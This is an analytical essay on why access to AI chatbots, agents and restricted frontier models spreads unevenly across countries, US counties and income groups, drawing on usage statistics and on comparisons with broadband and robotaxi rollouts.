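When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people in East Los Angeles and Beverly Hills could open it on the same day, whereas a fibre network takes years to cover a single city. But people in richer countries use AI chatbots much more than people in poorer ones, and developers now release some of their most capable systems in stages. The old pattern shows up more in how much people use chatbots and which version they can get than in where the service is available.

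### Free users and falling prices

CTV News reported that OpenAI passed one billion active users less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, and in September 2026 the company counted 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users. It is easier to reach one billion monthly users than one billion weekly users, because the monthly count includes people who open the app only once or twice a month.

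Most of these people pay nothing. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so about 94% used the free version. Subscribers, business customers and investors cover most of its cost, a very large cross-subsidy. OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising. Within six weeks, a trial was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year, or about 12 cents a year for each free user.

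An AI company that sells advertising has a new reason to care where its users live, because advertisers pay more to reach people with money to spend. The company could offer free users in rich countries longer conversations or a better model, much as advertising led LinkNYC to concentrate its kiosks in Manhattan.

Prices have fallen fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $20 today would cost about $1.50 in a year and 12 cents in two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even at the slowest rate, the $20 task would cost about $2 after two years.

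Epoch AI has also found that the best models people can download and run on a consumer graphics card trail the strongest ones by a year or less. A suitable card still costs hundreds of dollars, so these downloadable models help small businesses and schools more than they help the poorest households.

This is good evidence for the delay view. If prices keep falling, someone who cannot afford today's best model will be able to afford an equally good one within a year or two, although the best model will have improved by then too. An older model may be just as useful to a pupil who wants help with algebra, but less useful to a small law firm whose rival has the newest one.

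### Use by country

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code on request. It starts with anonymised records from its own software, then adjusts for population, internet access and the popularity of other devices. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 147 economies in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. The estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where coverage is limited (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026).

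The figures below up to March 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest ones come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告* (2026). "Global North" loosely means the world's richer countries, and "Global South" means the poorer ones.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
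| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North's rate divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap between North and South has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has hardly changed because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups. The South gained 3.1 points in roughly a year. At that pace it would take about four years to reach the North's current level, and the North's level would probably be higher by then.

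Much of the gap comes from differences in internet access. Microsoft puts the share of people online at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use in the first quarter by these shares implies that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI. If the South had as much internet access as the North, and its new internet users took up AI at the same rate as its existing ones, about 21% of its working-age population would use AI instead of 15.4%, closing nearly half of the gap.

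The true effect would probably be smaller, since people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have fewer digital skills. Microsoft also uses internet access to produce its estimates, so the estimates are bound to follow it to some extent. Still, the remaining half of the gap is evidence against the software view, because people who are already online can mostly use a chatbot at no extra cost.

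A country can use the leading AI models widely without building them. In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4% in Singapore used AI. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%. San Francisco residents got robotaxis early because the companies tested them there, but living near the developer does not seem to matter much for chatbots.

Anthropic measures use of its Claude chatbot with an index that divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. An index of 2 means twice the use expected from population alone. In August 2025 the index was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much as the average one in India.

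Microsoft's figure for Singapore is only about four times the average for the Global South. The gap in use may be larger than the gap in users, as it was for many older technologies, though Claude's popularity with programmers probably exaggerates it. Use is also uneven within poorer countries. Anthropic found in a separate study that Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi account for more than half of India's Claude use.

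Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% (Anthropic, 2026). The change is small and covers a short period, but under the delay view this share should fall.

### Language as a local cost

A chatbot can be available everywhere and still work better for some people than for others. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after adjusting for national income and internet access, use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little written text for training models. A subscriber who writes in Lao may therefore pay the same as one who writes in English but get worse answers, much as AT&T's customers paid $55 a month for very different speeds.

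Models have improved a great deal in some languages. On a widely used test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English in 2023. GPT-4o's gap was nine points in 2024, and on a harder test GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other.

AI use in Japan rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft attributes part of the growth to models getting better at Japanese. But the models also improved in other ways, and new national AI policies took effect, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from better Japanese.

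For a chatbot company, the closest equivalent to digging a trench is adapting a model to a language. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs $2 million and each new user is worth $5. The company needs 400,000 users to break even, which is about 0.3% of speakers for a language with 120 million, but 5% for a language with eight million. Training one model on many languages at once may spread the cost between them. A company that chose languages by the share of speakers it needed to sign up would leave out small languages even where their speakers were well off.

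### Counties and states in the US

*Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 32.9% of working-age people used AI in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in counties with smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones. Rates were highest in Maryland, Utah, Texas, Virginia and New Jersey. West Virginia and Mississippi, which are poor, had low rates, but so did Vermont and Maine, whose populations are relatively old and rural.

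Age explains part of the rural gap in AI use. AI use averaged 28.6% in counties with a high share of residents aged 18 to 24 and 20.3% in others, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, told Fortune (2026) that a large gap remained even after controlling for age and wealth.

The rural figures are less certain than the urban ones. Many small counties have too few Microsoft users to measure, so Misra and colleagues combined each county's own records with its neighbours' records, the statewide pattern, and the county's age structure and urban or rural status. For Harding, New Mexico, which has 635 people, the estimate comes almost entirely from this added information, so it is largely a prediction of how much people in such a county would use AI.

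The records also come mostly from desktop and laptop computers. Misra and colleagues adjusted for smartphone ownership, but they could still miss people who use AI only on a phone. To check their estimates, they removed one state at a time and predicted AI use in its larger counties from the rest of the country. The predictions differed from their full estimates by two percentage points on average, which is small compared with a 16.7-point gap between urban and rural areas. However, this check only compares the model's estimates with each other, because nobody has an independent count of AI users by county.

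Income predicts Claude use well across countries but much less clearly across US states. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use per person between states. If one state's share of these workers was 10% higher than another's, its use per person was about 3.6% higher. Claude is good at programming, so it is more useful in a state with many programmers, whatever the state's average income.

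The states are becoming more alike. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the top five states' share of use per person fell from 30% to 24%. To estimate when the gap might close, Appel and colleagues assumed that every state is moving towards an index of 1, and that the logarithm of its index shrinks by the same proportion each quarter:

log(index after n quarters) = βⁿ × log(index now).

If β is 0.9, a state with an index of 2 will fall to about 1.4 in 20 months and to 1.1 in just under five years. From the first three months of data, Anthropic estimated that the states would be roughly equal in two to five years. Convergence then slowed, and in March Anthropic's estimate was five to nine years. Even that would be much faster than earlier technologies of similar economic importance, which took about half a century to spread evenly across the country.

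### Use at work and the value of practice

Gallup reported in November 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. About a quarter of businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December, but in computing and publishing more than 60% did.

The share of employees whose company uses AI can be much higher than the share of companies that use it, when the companies using it are larger than the rest. If 25 companies with 60 employees each use AI and 75 companies with ten employees each do not, a quarter of the companies use it, but two-thirds of the employees work for one that does. Some people also use a chatbot at work even though their employer has not adopted one.

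People who start early may get better at using AI. In Anthropic's March data, those who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was three to four points after adjusting for the task and other factors. If practice is the reason, a place that starts late will stay behind for a while even after it gets the same tools. But people who found Claude useless have probably stopped using it, so the remaining early users would look more successful even if nobody had learned anything.

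### Staged access by price, country and permission

Developers can limit who gets a system even when serving one more customer costs very little. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases, for customers on its more expensive plans. According to Fortune, it extended them on 2 December to people paying $20 a month. The wait of about three months was short, but the price is still a barrier for people with low incomes, since $240 a year is 10% of an income of $2,400, compared with 0.3% of an income of $80,000.

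Access to Meta's Muse, a competing agent, depends on the user's country. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. Local payment systems and laws matter more for an agent that makes purchases than for a chatbot, so a company has reasons to launch one country at a time. If Muse takes years to reach poorer countries, the software view will look much weaker for agents than for chatbots.

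Anthropic requires permission for access to some of its models. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

The safety argument for giving defenders access first is strong. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for staff to repair can also help a criminal exploit it, and the developer cannot tell from the request alone which of them is asking. Early access lets defenders repair some flaws before attackers have the same tool. People who never use the model also benefit if they rely on the repaired software.

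The restriction still favours organisations with more resources. A large bank has security specialists who can complete an application and act on what the model finds. A rural hospital or a small water company may have no such specialists, and would remain exposed to any flaw that nobody else reports. A developer could reduce this disadvantage by approving security firms that work for many small organisations, without opening the model to everyone.

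Axios reported in November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that withheld a model could still use it for its own research and products, so it would get much of the benefit while people outside could be exposed to some of the risk.

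The case for rationing therefore has some support, but less than it might seem. Anthropic sells the public the same model that its restricted service uses, with safeguards, which limits people much less than withholding the model would. Unreleased models are a better example of rationing, but outsiders cannot easily judge how much they are missing.

### Which features predict who comes first

Six features from the earlier rollouts help predict who will get an AI service first: the cost of adding a place, the skills and equipment customers need, their ability to pay, restrictions on access, scarce computing power, and liability.

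Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Better-paid work also tends to use more computing. In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations typically used twice as many tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, as those from the worst-paid third. If chips remain scarce, well-paid users will be able to outbid others for the computing that the most demanding work needs, even if simple questions stay free.

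Liability, the cost of being held responsible for mistakes, gives a company a reason to avoid places where mistakes are more likely or more expensive, even if customers there would pay.

| Feature | Chatbot | Medical diagnosis system | Household robot | Restricted frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of adding a place | Very low, apart from language | Connecting to each hospital's records | Delivery and repairs | Very low |
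| Computing power | Low for simple questions | Moderate | Depends on how much the robot does on board | High |
| Skills or equipment needed | A device and a connection | Tests, records and trained staff | A suitable home | Specialist staff |
| Liability | Usually low | High | High | High if someone misuses it |
| Who pays | Users, advertisers and investors | Hospitals, insurers or governments | Households or care providers | Large organisations |
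| Restriction | Few limits on ordinary use | Medical regulation | Product-safety rules | The developer approves each customer |

A basic chatbot should reach almost everyone with an internet connection, and the first heavy users should be young people, graduates and office workers. The gap between richer and poorer countries should shrink as internet connections and chatbots' language quality improve. Internet users in the Global North are now about 1.3 times as likely to use AI as those in the South. The prediction will prove too optimistic if that ratio is no lower in 2030, or if companies withdraw their free versions from countries where advertising earns little.

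Medical diagnosis software is harder to spread because it has to be connected to each hospital's patient records and staff have to be trained to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs the company $200,000 per site and that it earns $5 per case after running costs. It then needs 40,000 cases to recover the money, which would take about five months at a city hospital with 100,000 cases a year and ten years at a rural clinic with 4,000. Companies are therefore likely to serve large, well-funded hospitals first, even though the software could do more good where there are few doctors.

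A government with a severe shortage of doctors might instead accept more risk and pay for the system in rural clinics first, much as officials in Wuhan let robotaxis start in an outlying district. The prediction would be wrong if small clinics got the system as early as large hospitals without special funding. Counting the clinics licensed to use the system would not be enough to test this, because a clinic gains very little if it cannot carry out the tests the system recommends.

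A household robot is the closest of the four to a robotaxi. If, for illustration, a repair technician costs $100,000 a year and looks after 200 robots within driving distance, each owner has to cover $500 a year. With only 20 robots nearby, each has to cover $5,000. Companies are therefore likely to serve richer households in and around large cities first and rural households last. But customers can also own a robot. If it rarely breaks, or the owner can post a faulty part back to the factory, a company could sell it nationwide from the start, as it would a washing machine. If urban and rural households with similar incomes bought robots at similar rates and waited about as long for repairs, that would show that density mattered less than predicted.

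When a developer restricts access to a frontier model (one of the most capable systems of its time), the first users will probably be governments and large organisations it already knows, mostly in its own country. Distance and density should hardly matter. A developer could test this by publishing how many organisations applied, how many it approved and how long they waited, broken down by size and country. The prediction would be wrong if small and foreign applicants were approved as often and as quickly as large domestic ones with similar expertise. Who gets access first would matter much less if the developer opened an equally capable version to everyone within a few months.

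### Where the comparison is weak

The earlier cases are few and mostly American. Much of the evidence on broadband upgrades is about AT&T, and most of the evidence on robotaxis is about Waymo. Both companies operate under US law and sell to a population that is rich by world standards. The rollout could be very different in a country where the government owns the telephone network or decides which AI models people may use.

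Figures for a place can also hide differences among the people who live there. A fibre line serves a whole home, so a map of homes shows fairly well who can get it, but each person in a home can have a separate chatbot account, or none. Suppose 30% of people use AI in each of two counties. In one, rich and poor residents use it at the same rate. In the other, 50% of the richer half and 10% of the poorer half use it. The two counties would look identical in Microsoft's county figures. A survey that asks individuals about their income, job and use of AI would be better evidence of who is left out than another map.

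AI services can also change much faster than networks. A city with fibre will still have it next year, but a developer can replace a free model with a weaker one overnight, or give everyone a better one. Early access is therefore less secure than it was with fibre, and people who get access late may be less disadvantaged.

Having access to AI is also different from sharing in its profits. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the US economy in 2030. In its more moderate scenarios, wages hold steady or rise. When growth is faster than ever before, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. A translator could use an excellent chatbot for free and still lose $10,000 a year because her clients have it too. Rules about service areas would not help her, and she would need higher pay elsewhere, public support, or a claim on the profits through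 taxes or ownership.

### Remedies with an AI counterpart

The closest counterpart to a broadband bill subsidy is a government paying for people's AI subscriptions. In February 2025 Estonia announced AI Leap, a partnership between the state and private companies to bring AI tools into schools. The plan was to start that September with 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers, and to train the teachers. The training matters because Estonia's pupils are mostly online already, so lack of skills is probably a bigger obstacle for them than lack of internet access.

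As with the Affordable Connectivity Program, some of the money may go to people who would have used the service anyway. Counting accounts would show only how many pupils had signed up. To find out what the programme added, Estonia could have introduced it in randomly chosen schools first and compared pupils' learning there with learning in schools still waiting.

Grants for networks still matter where people are offline. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connection or computing they need to use AI. Governments could also pay for text and speech recordings in small languages and let any developer train AI on them, which would lower the cost of entry for every company instead of rewarding one.

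Public computing is the nearest equivalent to Chattanooga's fibre network. Since 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot that gives researchers access to computing power and AI models, some of which companies donate. This can help a university that cannot outbid a bank for chips, but it does not offer a service to the public, and somebody has to keep paying to replace outdated chips.

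A legal duty to serve could require a minimum quality in each national language, or a fair application process for small hospitals that want a restricted model. The targets in broadband contracts would not suit AI, because requiring a chatbot to be available in every postcode would change almost nothing. A government would have the most leverage when the developer wanted something from it, such as a public contract or permission to build a data centre, as New York did when Charter wanted its merger approved.
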